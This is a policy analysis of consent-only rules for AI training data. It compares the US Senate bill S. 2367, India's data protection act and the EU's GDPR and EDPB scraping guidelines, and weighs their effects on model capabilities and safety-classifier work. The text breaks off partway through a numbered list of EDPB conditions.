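# Consent-only rules for AI training data: effects on model capabilities and safety work

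## What a consent-only rule would ask of AI developers

A consent-only, or "opt-in", rule is a law that forbids companies from training artificial intelligence (AI) on a person's data or work unless that person has agreed beforehand. Developers today mostly train under looser rules. Some countries let them use whatever they can lawfully read, and others have "opt-out" rules, which allow training until the person objects. No large country applies a strict consent-only rule to AI training, although a bill in the US Senate and India's data protection act are both based on consent.

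The dispute is mainly about material that developers copy from the public web. A large model needs billions of texts or images, and nobody gave permission for much of this material to be used in AI training. Supporters of a consent-only rule want people to control how their work and information about their private lives are used. Critics doubt that a developer could ask so many people, and they expect models to be worse if it had to.

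### From web page to model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers need different data at different stages of building one, and consent is much harder to get for some stages than for others.

Collecting training data starts with a crawler, a program that opens a web page, stores a copy and follows the links to further pages. Many developers build on Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind three widely used corpora (collections of text or images on which models train), all derived from Common Crawl. The largest covered about 45 million web domains. Site owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force of its own, and the convention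 dates from the 1990s, long before anyone crawled the web to train chatbots.

Developers then filter the data with programs that delete duplicates, low-quality pages and explicit or harmful material. Some programs also remove addresses and other personal details. The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model learns to predict each next token as an algorithm makes small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that any single item has only a limited influence on the weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers cannot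 easily delete personal data from a trained model. An objection made after pretraining therefore changes little, which is the practical reason for requiring consent beforehand.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on much smaller datasets. Paid workers write sample answers to instructions and rank the model's own attempts, and some companies also use people's conversations with their chatbots. Developers also train safety classifiers, smaller models that label text or images as harmful or harmless, to clean a corpus and to guard a model after its public release. A classifier learns to recognise threats, abuse or weapons instructions from examples of such material.

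Consent is easiest to arrange for fine-tuning, because a company has contracts with its workers and accounts for its users. When it crawls the web, it has no relationship with most of the people whose pages it copies. Training safety classifiers poses a different problem, because someone who wrote a death threat has little reason to sign a consent form that admits to it.

### The scale of rules

Lawmakers can choose from roughly five kinds of rule, which differ in whether a person's silence counts as consent and in the stage at which they apply.

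| Rule | What silence means | Where it acts | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Yes, and an objection does not count | Hardly anywhere, beyond a demand for lawful access | Singapore's copyright exception |
| Opt-out | Yes, until someone objects | The crawl | EU copyright law |
| Open licence only | No, but a standing permission is enough | Filtering | The Common Pile, a text corpus |
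| Compulsory paid licence | Yes, and an objection does not count, but the developer pays | After release, through a share of revenue | India's copyright proposal |
| Prior consent from each person | No | Every stage | The US Senate bill |

Singapore lets anyone with lawful access copy works for computational analysis, commercial or not. Japan has a similar exception with more conditions. Official guidance there excludes, for example, material behind technical barriers, including robots.txt. The United States' place on the scale is unsettled. American developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts judge case by case, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In March 2026 the UK government put the number of American cases at over 70, and Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI lawsuits in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November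 2026*. Harfield writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners.

The EU has the best-known opt-out. Its text and data mining exception allows copying for automated analysis without the rights holder's permission, unless they have reserved that use. For online works the reservation has to be machine-readable, and in practice it is usually a line in robots.txt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. Courts are still deciding how far the exception reaches. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice in November that training a language model involves copying protected works, then examined whether the exception covers those copies. He considered the training questions hypothetical in this case because nothing indicated that Google had trained on the claimant's articles.

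Creators complain that an opt-out leaves all the work to them. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, a position paper from Sony AI, argue that an opt-out amounts to opt-in by default. Copies of a work appear across the web, and its creator can neither mark every copy nor notify every developer. The opt-out signal may not come from the creator. Platforms and hosting companies often write robots.txt for thousands of customers at once, a practice that Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, calls delegated consent. Some developers dislike opt-outs too, and told the UK government that the copyright exception would have little effect if objecting became easy.

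The UK government preferred an opt-out when it opened a consultation in December 2024. Only 3% of respondents supported that option, and the government dropped its preference in March 2026. Creators and their organisations sent most of the 11,520 responses, many of them from templates, so the figure is a poor measure of public opinion. Australia has moved the other way. Its government ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025 but was considering an opt-out a year later. The Creators' Rights Alliance protested against the opt-out in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

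An open licence is a rights holder's permission for anyone to reuse a work, sometimes on conditions such as naming the author. Under an open-licence-only rule, a developer would keep works that carry such a licence or whose copyright has expired, and delete the rest. This is a loose form of consent, because someone who put a photograph under an open licence in 2009 agreed to reuse by strangers but almost certainly did not have AI training in mind.

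India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory paid licence in December 2025. According to Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), developers could train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and rights holders could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of revenue to a central body, which would pass royalties to rights holders who had registered their works. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency reported in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) that the committee that drafted the plan had rejected free data mining exceptions and voluntary licensing. The plan is hard to classify as lax or strict because it pays creators but removes their veto. It has stalled. The government had promised a second paper by February 2026, but nobody had yet prepared it by October, according to the Hindustan Times article *Centre's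 AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Any rule that requires separate permissions faces an objection about cost. Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the Delhi High Court, in a case over ChatGPT, held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. The court was considering copyright licences, but a consent-only rule would also cover people who own no copyright.

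### The rights holder and the data subject

Debates about training data often confuse two kinds of permission, which come from different people under different laws. Copyright belongs to a work's creator or to whoever has since acquired the rights. It protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a journalist may use new wording to report what a rival's article revealed. Privacy law protects the data subject, the person whom personal data is about, who is often not the person who wrote it. New wording does not help data subjects, because their concern is the facts themselves.

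A developer can have either the rights holder's permission or the data subject's without the other. Someone may publish a family memoir under an open licence, for example, without having asked the relatives who appear in it. The EDPB also treats the two separately. In its example of acceptable scraping, the developer excludes works whose owners have objected but must still put safeguards in place for the people described in the remaining text. India's copyright proposal would remove the rights holder's right to refuse, while its data protection act starts from the data subject's consent.

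Each side may also include several people. Hutiri and colleagues give the example of a music track, in which singers, a songwriter, a producer and the owner of a sampled recording may all hold rights.

Under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *From Clicks to Consensus*). According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), neither publishing something on an open web page nor leaving out a robots.txt file meets that test. The EDPB regards consent as mostly unworkable for scraping, and private developers in Europe usually rely on legitimate interest, which allows them to process personal data without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the developer's interest.

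### A forum post about a neighbour

Suppose that in 2011 a man with the username gardener58 wrote on a local forum that his neighbour, whom he named, had stopped taking her heart tablets after a bad reaction, and quoted what she had told him about it. Fifteen years later, a crawler reaches the page.

Up to three parties might have to agree before a developer could train on this post. The man owns the copyright in his sentences. The company that runs the forum may hold a licence to them under its terms of service, and such licences have commercial value. Reddit, for example, has deals that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. The neighbour probably has no copyright in the post, but it describes her health. Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, which also include data on religion, ethnicity, politics and sexuality, and the GDPR forbids processing any of them unless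 an exception applies.

Both people may be hard to find. The man's email address may have lapsed, and the forum may have closed, leaving only a copy in an archive. Dozens of women may share the neighbour's name, and she may have died without learning of the post. The EDPB discusses a similar case, in which a developer collects forum and social media pages going back 20 years. It accepts that the developer may be unable to contact the thousands or millions of people concerned and may publish a general notice on its website instead. By contrast, it expects individual notices when a developer scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people with known names and email addresses. Both examples are about informing people. Getting their consent is harder because they have to reply.

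The EDPB concedes that a developer often cannot tell whether a page contains special category data until after scraping it. Under strict prior consent, the developer would have to ask permission from someone it can learn about only by reading a page it is not yet allowed to copy.

Free use would let the developer keep the post, and an opt-out rule would too unless the forum had blocked crawlers, which neither the man nor the neighbour controls. An open-licence rule would remove the post unless the man or the forum had released it under such a licence. India's scheme would pay the man if he had registered his post, which is very unlikely, and would pay the neighbour nothing. Prior consent needs all three agreements, so in practice the post would disappear from the corpus. The developer could try to remove only the medical story, but software would have to find every such passage in billions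 of pages, and the man would still have to agree.

### A data commons

A data commons is a pool of data that many may use under shared rules set by law or by a community. Longpre and colleagues use the term more loosely, applying it to the open web itself, which has no membership and few binding rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) follows the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished open access, where anyone may take anything, from a commons that a defined group governs. Ostrom found that fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries tended to have clear boundaries, rules that members could help change, monitoring, and penalties that grew with the offence.

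Under individual consent, a developer asks each person about a particular use, whereas in a commons, a community or a legislature gives permission once for many uses, and someone checks that users keep to the terms. The Choral Data Trust, one of the examples in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), built a dataset for AI training with 15 British choirs and appointed a data steward. Outside partners can train models on the dataset. Communities can also label traditional knowledge with restrictions on later use that stay with the data. These labels put the community's consent before the individual's.

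Kyi and colleagues would extend group decisions to the public. They propose consent assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence, deliberate, and decide whether to consent on behalf of everyone the data affects, possibly with conditions. They argue that one record often concerns several people, and that someone who clicks "agree" cannot foresee later uses such as AI training. The assemblies are a speculative design and have not yet been tried.

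An assembly could decide whether the forum post may be used for training without finding the neighbour. But it could also decide against her wishes, and a consent-only rule is meant to give her an individual veto. The GDPR's definition of consent probably doesn't let other people agree on her behalf, so a commons that included her story would need its own legal basis.

### What a test of the rule would have to show

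Three questions apply to every law, model and dataset that comes close to a consent-only rule. The first is how much capability a model loses when the rule shrinks its corpus. The second is who is missing from the data, since people who agree to take part differ from people who do not, a distortion known as selection bias. Kyi and colleagues expect it even from browser extensions that refuse online tracking, because the people who install them are likely to differ from those who do not. The third is what happens to the harmful material that safety teams use to train classifiers and for red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output.

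No developer has built a leading model under strict prior consent, and existing projects have tested only parts of such a rule. Some developers have used only openly licensed text, but without asking the people it describes. Others have honoured opt-outs or removed a single kind of source, such as newspapers. Researchers who obtained consent from every participant were collecting a modest set of images, whereas pretraining takes billions of pages.

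## Two laws built on consent: a US Senate bill and India's data protection act

The closest things to a consent-only rule are a US bill that Congress has not passed and an Indian act whose main duties have not yet taken effect. The US bill is a few pages long and has no exemptions. India's act is also based on consent, but it does not cover much of the public web or most research.

### What the Senate bill covers

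US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (S. 2367) in July 2025. The bill would create a federal tort, allowing individuals to sue anyone who collects, uses, processes, sells or otherwise exploits their "covered data" without their express, prior consent.

Covered data includes any information that someone could reasonably link to a specific individual, even indirectly. The bill's examples include IP addresses, location data, browsing history and inferred profiles. Covered data also includes any copyrighted work an individual has made, whether or not the copyright is registered. The bill therefore applies one rule to rights holders and data subjects. In the example of the forum post, the neighbour could sue because the post describes her, and gardener58 could sue because he wrote it. The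 company that runs the forum could not sue, because only individuals have a claim.

This focus on individuals would be awkward for publishers. Today, a newspaper that owns the copyright in its reporters' articles can license its archive to a developer. Under the bill, the developer would apparently need the reporters' consent too, because they wrote the articles.

The bill applies as soon as data is collected. A developer that crawls a page and later filters out the personal details has already collected them, so filtering would reduce the harm but not remove the liability. Common Crawl, which collects pages but doesn't train models, would also be liable. Anyone who "aided and abetted" a violation could be sued too.

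The bill also covers a model's output. Its definition of exploiting data extends to a generative system producing covered data about an individual, including content that imitates the individual's work. Read literally, the bill would require a senator's consent even for a chatbot to give an accurate summary of the senator's voting record.

### What counts as consent

Under the bill, consent is a clear, affirmative act that comes before the data is used. It must be freely given, informed, unambiguous and specific to that use. The defendant must prove that consent was given. Consent is invalid if it is obtained by coercion or deception, or if a company makes it a condition of using a product and uses the data for more than the product reasonably needs. For example, a chatbot company could process a user's question to answer it, but could not refuse service to people who did not want their conversations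 used for training.

When a third party will use the data, the company must name that party when it asks the individual for consent. It must present the name itself, not just a link, separately from any privacy policy or terms of service and in a way that ensures the person sees and acknowledges it.

These conditions would probably rule out open licences as a form of consent, since an open licence is not limited to one specific use and does not name each recipient. Publishing a dataset for download raises the same problem, because even if every contributor agreed, the publisher could not have told them who would download it. Safety researchers often share data this way so that others can check their results.

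### No exemption for public data, research or safety

Consent is the only defence in the bill. The bill does not exclude information that is already public, even if the person posted it themselves, and it does not mention fair use, research, journalism or security. Its only limit on scope is that the conduct must be in or affect interstate or foreign commerce. American courts usually read that phrase broadly, so the bill could well cover a university laboratory that published a model online.

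The bill's wording covers safety classifiers, which only label text, as well as generative AI. Its definition of exploiting data "includes" training a generative system, whereas the bill defines most of its other terms by what they "mean". Generative training is therefore one example among others, and the ordinary senses of "collect", "use" and "process" still apply. A company that gathered abusive messages to train a classifier would need consent from the people who sent them and from any targets the messages identified. Without that consent, even someone who had sent death threats could sue the company for using them.

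A court might well refuse to award him anything, and might find parts of the bill incompatible with free speech. But a company's lawyers would have to advise on the text as it stands, and the people who collect abuse data would have no statutory protection.

The bill also gives no start date and does not settle what happens to existing models. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) points out that developers could not tell whether they would be liable for models already trained or have to retrain them on permitted material.

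### Ten million people at $1,000 each

A person who wins a case could recover their actual loss, three times the profits from the use of their data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest. The court could also award punitive damages and legal costs, and order the defendant to stop.

Suppose a corpus contains covered data on ten million identifiable people. This is an assumption, and probably a low one for a web corpus, given that the largest in the Longpre audit covered about 45 million domains. If all ten million sued and won, the minimum would be

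10,000,000 × $1,000 = $10 billion.

The $1,000 minimum applies to each person who wins, so someone with 500 posts in the corpus would have the same minimum as someone with one. Each developer would be liable separately, however, so if five companies trained on the same archive, the total would be $50 billion.

Three times a person's share of the profits would exceed the $1,000 minimum only if that share were more than about $333. If a court divided profits equally among the ten million people, the developer would have to make more than $3.3 billion in profit from their data to reach that point.

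Most people would never sue on their own for $1,000, so the actual total depends on class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The bill makes these easier by cancelling any earlier agreement to go to arbitration or to give up joint claims. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that fewer than 10% of people usually claim in class settlements. If 10% of the ten million claimed and only they were paid, the total would be $1 billion. In the largest copyright settlement over AI so far, claims covered 91% of the works. A 91% claim rate here would bring the total to $9.1 billion.

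### The authors' settlement as a price

That settlement is the best available evidence of what mass claims over training data cost. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). In August 2025 the two sides agreed to settle, and a different judge gave final approval in July 2026.

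Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the works. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million, and Writer Beware put the amount left after all costs at about $3,127 per claimed work. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split this equally with their publishers. Two appeals by law firms over fees and a third by a class member over the settlement's terms may delay payment.

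Anthropic had won on the question of training, but it settled because it still risked large damages. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss. The maximum for all the works on the list was about $72 billion.

So the $3,000 is a price for copying from pirate sites, set under the threat of a much larger award, and it does not buy consent. Anthropic's payment settles claims about past copying and training, but not claims about the models' output or anything the company did from 25 August 2025. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented the authors, emphasised in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the deal does not license future training. Under S. 2367, a developer that wanted to keep using the books would still have to ask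 every author.

The class was also much narrower than the group the bill would protect. It included only books with a standard identifying number whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Authors who had not registered received nothing, and the people described in the books had no part in the case. S. 2367 would give both groups a claim. The minimum award would be a third of what the authors received per work, but far more people could claim it. The $10 billion in the example is nearly seven times the whole settlement.

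The case also gives some idea of what it costs to find people. The administrator combined records from more than 170 publishers, authors' associations, the US Copyright Office and commercial book databases. Notices apparently reached 506,194 potential claimants, who accounted for 99.5% of the works. The court expected the administrator's costs to be about $15 million, including claims handling, or roughly $30 for each person reached. At that rate, contacting ten million people would cost $300 million. That figure is very optimistic for the web, because no register lists the people described in forum posts. The case does suggest that developers could ask book authors for permission at a modest cost compared with what Anthropic paid to settle.

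Class actions also fit poorly with a consent law, because a member of an American class who ignores the notice is normally bound by the result. In the Anthropic case, class members submitted only 350 valid opt-outs. If people enforced S. 2367 mainly through class actions, most of them would give up their past claims without having agreed to do so.

### The argument over the bill

Hawley introduced the bill five days after he chaired a Senate hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works. The hearing was titled "Too Big to Prosecute?" (McDermott, *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies' Mass Theft*, 2025). The novelist David Baldacci told the senators that when he found an AI system could produce storylines like those in his books, it felt like theft of everything he had created. Hawley argued that creators had "zero recourse" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal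 Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025). Blumenthal wanted people to have their own legal tools instead of depending on government enforcement.

The Anthropic case partly supports the sponsors. Anthropic paid the authors because it had used pirate sites, and a developer that bought and scanned the same books would have owed them nothing under Alsup's reasoning. Someone whose medical history appears in a scraped forum post has an even weaker position. The sponsors' argument justifies giving these people a right to sue, but it does not justify letting them sue a researcher who studies threats, or sue over facts that people have published about themselves.

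The bill would allow AI companies to train on copyrighted works with consent, though some early accounts, including Axios (2025), made it sound like a ban. For a corpus of billions of pages, requiring consent may differ little from a ban in practice.

The main opposition in government comes from the White House. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the administration's March 2026 framework for AI legislation. In it, the administration took the view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, and suggested that Congress consider a voluntary system for rights holders to negotiate collectively. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence against a copyright claim. These objections concern copyright and do not address the bill's case for protecting data subjects.

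Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, has made a broader proposal. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included a similar right to sue over training without explicit consent. According to CFO Dive, it would allow statutory and punitive damages. Blackburn followed it with a draft bill of nearly 300 pages, which would also declare that training is not fair use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that the draft's core provisions would irreparably damage American technological leadership. The think tank's worry about losing ground to other countries also applies to S. 2367, a much narrower bill, since a developer abroad could train on the same web pages and would be hard to sue.

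S. 2367 has not advanced beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its referral there, on the day it was introduced, is the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). In late November 2026, Giella still listed it only among the bills introduced in this Congress. Unless it passes before the Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

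Narrower consent bills may have better prospects. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the People-First Chatbot Act, which would bar chatbot companies from training on minors' conversations, and on adults' conversations without affirmative consent. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require affirmative consent before a company trains on its users' information. Both were at the first stage of the legislative process in August 2026. They cover only a company's own users, who are easy to ask for consent, and would not restrict training on data crawled from the web.

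### India's act and its list of exceptions

India has already enacted a law based on consent. Under the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, an organisation may process a person's digital data only with their consent or for one of a short list of "legitimate uses". Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. People can withdraw it later. Foreign companies must also comply if they process the data to offer goods or services to people in India.

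The legitimate uses are much narrower than their name suggests, and none is a counterpart to the GDPR's legitimate interest. Most concern the state, legal duties, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and employment. The remaining one covers data that a person has voluntarily provided for a particular purpose, as long as they have not objected. Indian Kanoon's *Section 7 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) gives the example of a customer who shares her details with a pharmacy when she buys something. The pharmacy may use them only for the purpose she had in mind, and training a model would be another purpose.

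According to EY India (2025), the act does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public, or that someone else has published under a legal obligation. Without this exemption, a developer could hardly train on the Indian web. The act's own example of data made public is a person revealing information about herself while blogging. Developers therefore need no consent under the act for much of the personal data on social media, blogs and personal websites, although copyright may still be a problem.

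The exclusion depends on who published the information. If gardener58 had written about his own heart tablets, the passage would fall outside the act. Because he wrote about his neighbour's, and had no legal duty to do so, the act still protects her. A developer would have to work out whether each personal detail in billions of pages was published by the person it describes. Software can often guess from words like "my" and "her", but it would make mistakes with quotations, reposts and accounts under false names. News reports would be harder still, because journalists mostly write about other people.

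For the first five years of the act, the government can also issue decrees exempting any organisation or class of organisations from any provision for a set period. A ministry could use this power to help Indian AI companies without returning to parliament.

The Indian act's penalties are far smaller than the Senate bill's. A person can complain to the Data Protection Board, which can impose a fine, but the money goes to the state and the act gives the person no damages. The maximum fine for breaching the consent rules is 500 million rupees, or less than $6 million, compared with a minimum of $10 billion in the American example. Higher limits apply to security failures and to breaches of the rules on children's data. A large developer could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, though the Board's directions to stop might deter it more.

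None of this has yet affected training. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 responses, according to its Press Information Bureau. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, reported that the provisions on the Board took effect immediately. The rule on consent managers, registered intermediaries that let people give, check and withdraw consent in one place, followed a year later. Consent managers could make it cheaper for companies to ask their own users, but would not help them reach someone who appears in a stranger's post. The main duties start after 18 months, and DPDP Wiki's *Section 7* gives the date for the legitimate uses as 13 May 2027.

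### The research exemption

The act does not apply to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics if the organisation follows government standards and does not use the data to make a decision specific to the person concerned. The Government of India's *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025) set out these standards in their Second Schedule. Researchers must process the data lawfully and only for the research, use no more than they need, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, protect it against breaches, and delete it when neither the research nor any other law requires it. Whoever decides how to use the data is accountable for meeting the standards.

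These are ordinary good practice, and a safety team could meet them. It could collect threatening messages, remove names that the classifier does not need, store the messages securely and delete them at the end of the project, all without asking the senders for consent.

The condition on decisions is more of a problem for companies. A platform might study abusive accounts to improve its classifier and then suspend those accounts based on the same records. The suspension is a decision about a specific person, so the exemption would no longer cover the data. The platform would have to keep its research data separate from its enforcement work or find another legal ground for using the data.

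The act does not define research or restrict the exemption to universities and non-profit work. A company could argue that pretraining is research or a statistical use, since it extracts patterns from many texts and makes no decisions about the people they describe. If the Board and the courts agreed, most AI training would be exempt from the consent rule. If they read the exemption narrowly, commercial laboratories might not qualify even for safety work. The question will stay open until the act's main duties are in force and a case arises.

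### A licence that nobody can refuse

India's government proposed in 2025 to remove the need for consent to train on copyrighted works, through a compulsory licence paid for by a share of revenue. That proposal has stalled, so developers in India have neither the licence nor a clear right to train without it.

A levy on revenue grows with the developer's income, while damages per person grow with the number of people in the corpus. The levy's rate is not settled, but at 2%, for example, a developer would owe $10 billion only if its revenue reached $500 billion. A small company or a research group with no revenue would owe almost nothing for training on the same corpus, whereas under S. 2367 it would face the same minimum damages as the largest laboratory.

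If both Indian schemes applied to the forum post, gardener58 could not refuse, but his neighbour could unless the research exemption applied. S. 2367 would give each of them the right to refuse and a claim for damages.

### What is left of consent

The table applies the two laws to several kinds of material, leaving copyright in India aside.

| Material | S. 2367 | India's act from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
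| A woman's public blog post about her own illness | Her consent | No consent needed |
| A public post by someone else about her illness | Her consent and the writer's | Her consent, unless the use is research |
| Her conversations with a chatbot | Her consent, which cannot be a condition of service | Her consent, unless the use is research |
| Private threats against her, used to train a classifier | Her consent and the sender's | No consent needed if the work is research and leads to no decision about either of them |

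With its exceptions, India's act gives people control mainly over what others reveal about them and what they tell companies in private, and almost none over what they publish about themselves. This division is defensible, since a person whose illness is described on a neighbour's blog never chose to make it public. But the act does not help bloggers who object to AI training on their own posts, and it requires developers to sort pages by whether people published the information about themselves, which the pages often do not state.

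The exceptions in the Indian act also move the important decisions from individuals to officials. Under S. 2367, a person's refusal is final, however valuable the use would be to others. Under the Indian act, her refusal counts only after a regulator has decided that she had not made the information public herself, that the project was not research and that the developer had no exemption. The same exceptions let safety teams work with threatening and abusive material. If officials read "research" strictly, much of that work would need consent again, but a generous reading would exempt most commercial training too.

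## The GDPR and scraped training data

The GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data, and an organisation needs only one of them. Consent is one ground, but most private developers in Europe use another, legitimate interest. The organisation itself judges whether it qualifies, and a regulator or court may later disagree. Many people think of the GDPR as a consent law, probably because of cookie banners, but the duty to ask before setting cookies comes from another law, the ePrivacy Directive.

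The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its draft guidelines on scraping on 7 July 2026 and opened them to public consultation. They cover private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another party scraped. They do not cover a company's use of its own users' data. The EDPB concluded that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" and that the remaining legal bases were less likely to apply than legitimate interest.

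The GDPR's strict definition of consent does little to restrain scraping because it applies only to organisations that rely on consent as their legal basis. Making consent harder to get gives developers more reason to choose another basis.

### Interest, necessity and balance

A developer can rely on legitimate interest only if the interest is legitimate, the personal data is necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

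The first condition is easy to meet. In a December opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) required the interest to be lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot that helps users can qualify, as can building systems that detect fraud or security threats. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how people will use it, so the July guidelines recommend describing the aim more broadly and stating whether it is commercial or scientific.

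The necessity test is more demanding. Training on the data must serve the stated purpose, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less on people's privacy. The EDPB suggests narrower crawls, synthetic data (data that a program generates) and pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace names. Whether these alternatives are equally effective depends partly on how capable the resulting models are. If a model trained on a small, carefully chosen corpus performed as well as one trained on the open web, a European developer would find it much harder to justify scraping the rest of the web.

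The third condition, the balancing test, decides most disputes. It weighs the developer's interest against the effects on people, among which the EDPB lists their interest in controlling their own data, the risk of deepfakes, and a "chilling effect", where people may censor themselves if they feel watched. Sensitive data, data about children, and indiscriminate large-scale collection weigh more heavily against the developer. The difficulty of removing anything from a trained model also counts against the developer.

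### Two platforms

The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect when their data went online. The EDPB compares two content-sharing platforms. One is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that others may scrape what they upload, so they can reasonably expect developers to train on their content. The other blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to let people in and keep programs out) and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data, so they cannot reasonably expect a developer to take their content anyway.

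A person could upload the same photograph to both platforms without agreeing to AI training on either. The two cases differ because of the platforms' choices, although a platform's interests may conflict with those of its users. For example, a platform that earns money from licensing data may block crawlers to sell access. Many sites fall between the two examples because they neither warn about scraping nor forbid it.

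The guidelines treat the presence of robots.txt as an objection to scraping, but they don't treat its absence as consent. The EDPB advises developers to exclude sites that use it to oppose scraping. In practice, this adds an opt-out to privacy law that the site's owner exercises instead of the data subject.

The EDPB generally considers people more likely to expect reuse of information that they made public themselves. In the forum post example, this counts against gardener58, who wrote the post, but not against the neighbour whose illness he described. In Europe, publishing the information yourself is only one factor in the balancing test, whereas under India's act it removes the protection altogether.

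The guidelines give two further examples. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, without any measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text system may generally pass the test if it uses only freely accessible material that the people concerned have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright objections and adds several safeguards. An ordinary web corpus would not fit the second example, because it contains many pages on which people write about others. Most large developers therefore fall between the two examples, where the guidelines give no firm answer.

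### Tipping the balance back

If people's interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can still rely on legitimate interest by taking extra measures to reduce the harm. The EDPB gives a list, which is not exhaustive:

- leaving out publications that could put particular people at risk, for example of abuse or violence
- excluding certain types of data, and sites whose subject matter is especially sensitive
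- leaving out pages behind a login, and data that people do not realise is accessible
- setting other limits, such as a cut-off date
- publishing an up-to-date list of scraped sites and telling people about their rights
- letting people object before collection, possibly through an opt-out list that identifies their accounts
- deleting or anonymising unnecessary personal data as soon as possible
- replacing names and other direct identifiers with placeholders
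- reducing the risk that a model memorises and repeats its training data, for example by deleting duplicates

Measures that the law already requires do not count as extra. This rule may be hard to apply, because the EDPB also treats excluding certain data and sources as part of the ordinary duty to collect no more data than necessary.

The opt-out list comes closest to giving people a choice, but to use it they would have to know about the developer and remember where they had posted. It would help gardener58 more than his neighbour, who has no account on the forum. Some of the other measures would also change who appears in the corpus. Excluding sites on sensitive subjects, for example, would remove many support forums for people with HIV or depression, and models would probably learn less about how those people describe their own lives.

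### Sensitive data and a ruling on search engines

Processing special category data, such as health information, requires one of the GDPR's separate exceptions as well as a legitimate interest. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers data that the person concerned has clearly made public. Neither covers an online post about a neighbour's heart tablets if the neighbour has not consented or made the information public.

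Developers cannot reliably keep such passages out of a web corpus, so strictly applying the prohibition would make most large-scale scraping unlawful. The EDPB has looked for a way to avoid this result in a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The linked pages contained details such as their politics, religion and criminal cases. Google refused, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice through the French courts.

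The court found no exemption for search engines. But because a search engine lists pages under a person's name and does not write them, the court held that the prohibition applied to the operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to examine a link when the person concerned asked for its removal, but it did not have to check every page on the web in advance.

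The EDPB thinks that this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training if the developer meets four conditions:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The developer collects special category data only incidentally and residually. That means it does not want the data, tries to avoid collecting it and ends up with some anyway.
3. The developer cannot easily tell whether, or how much, special category data it is collecting, and so cannot prevent it.
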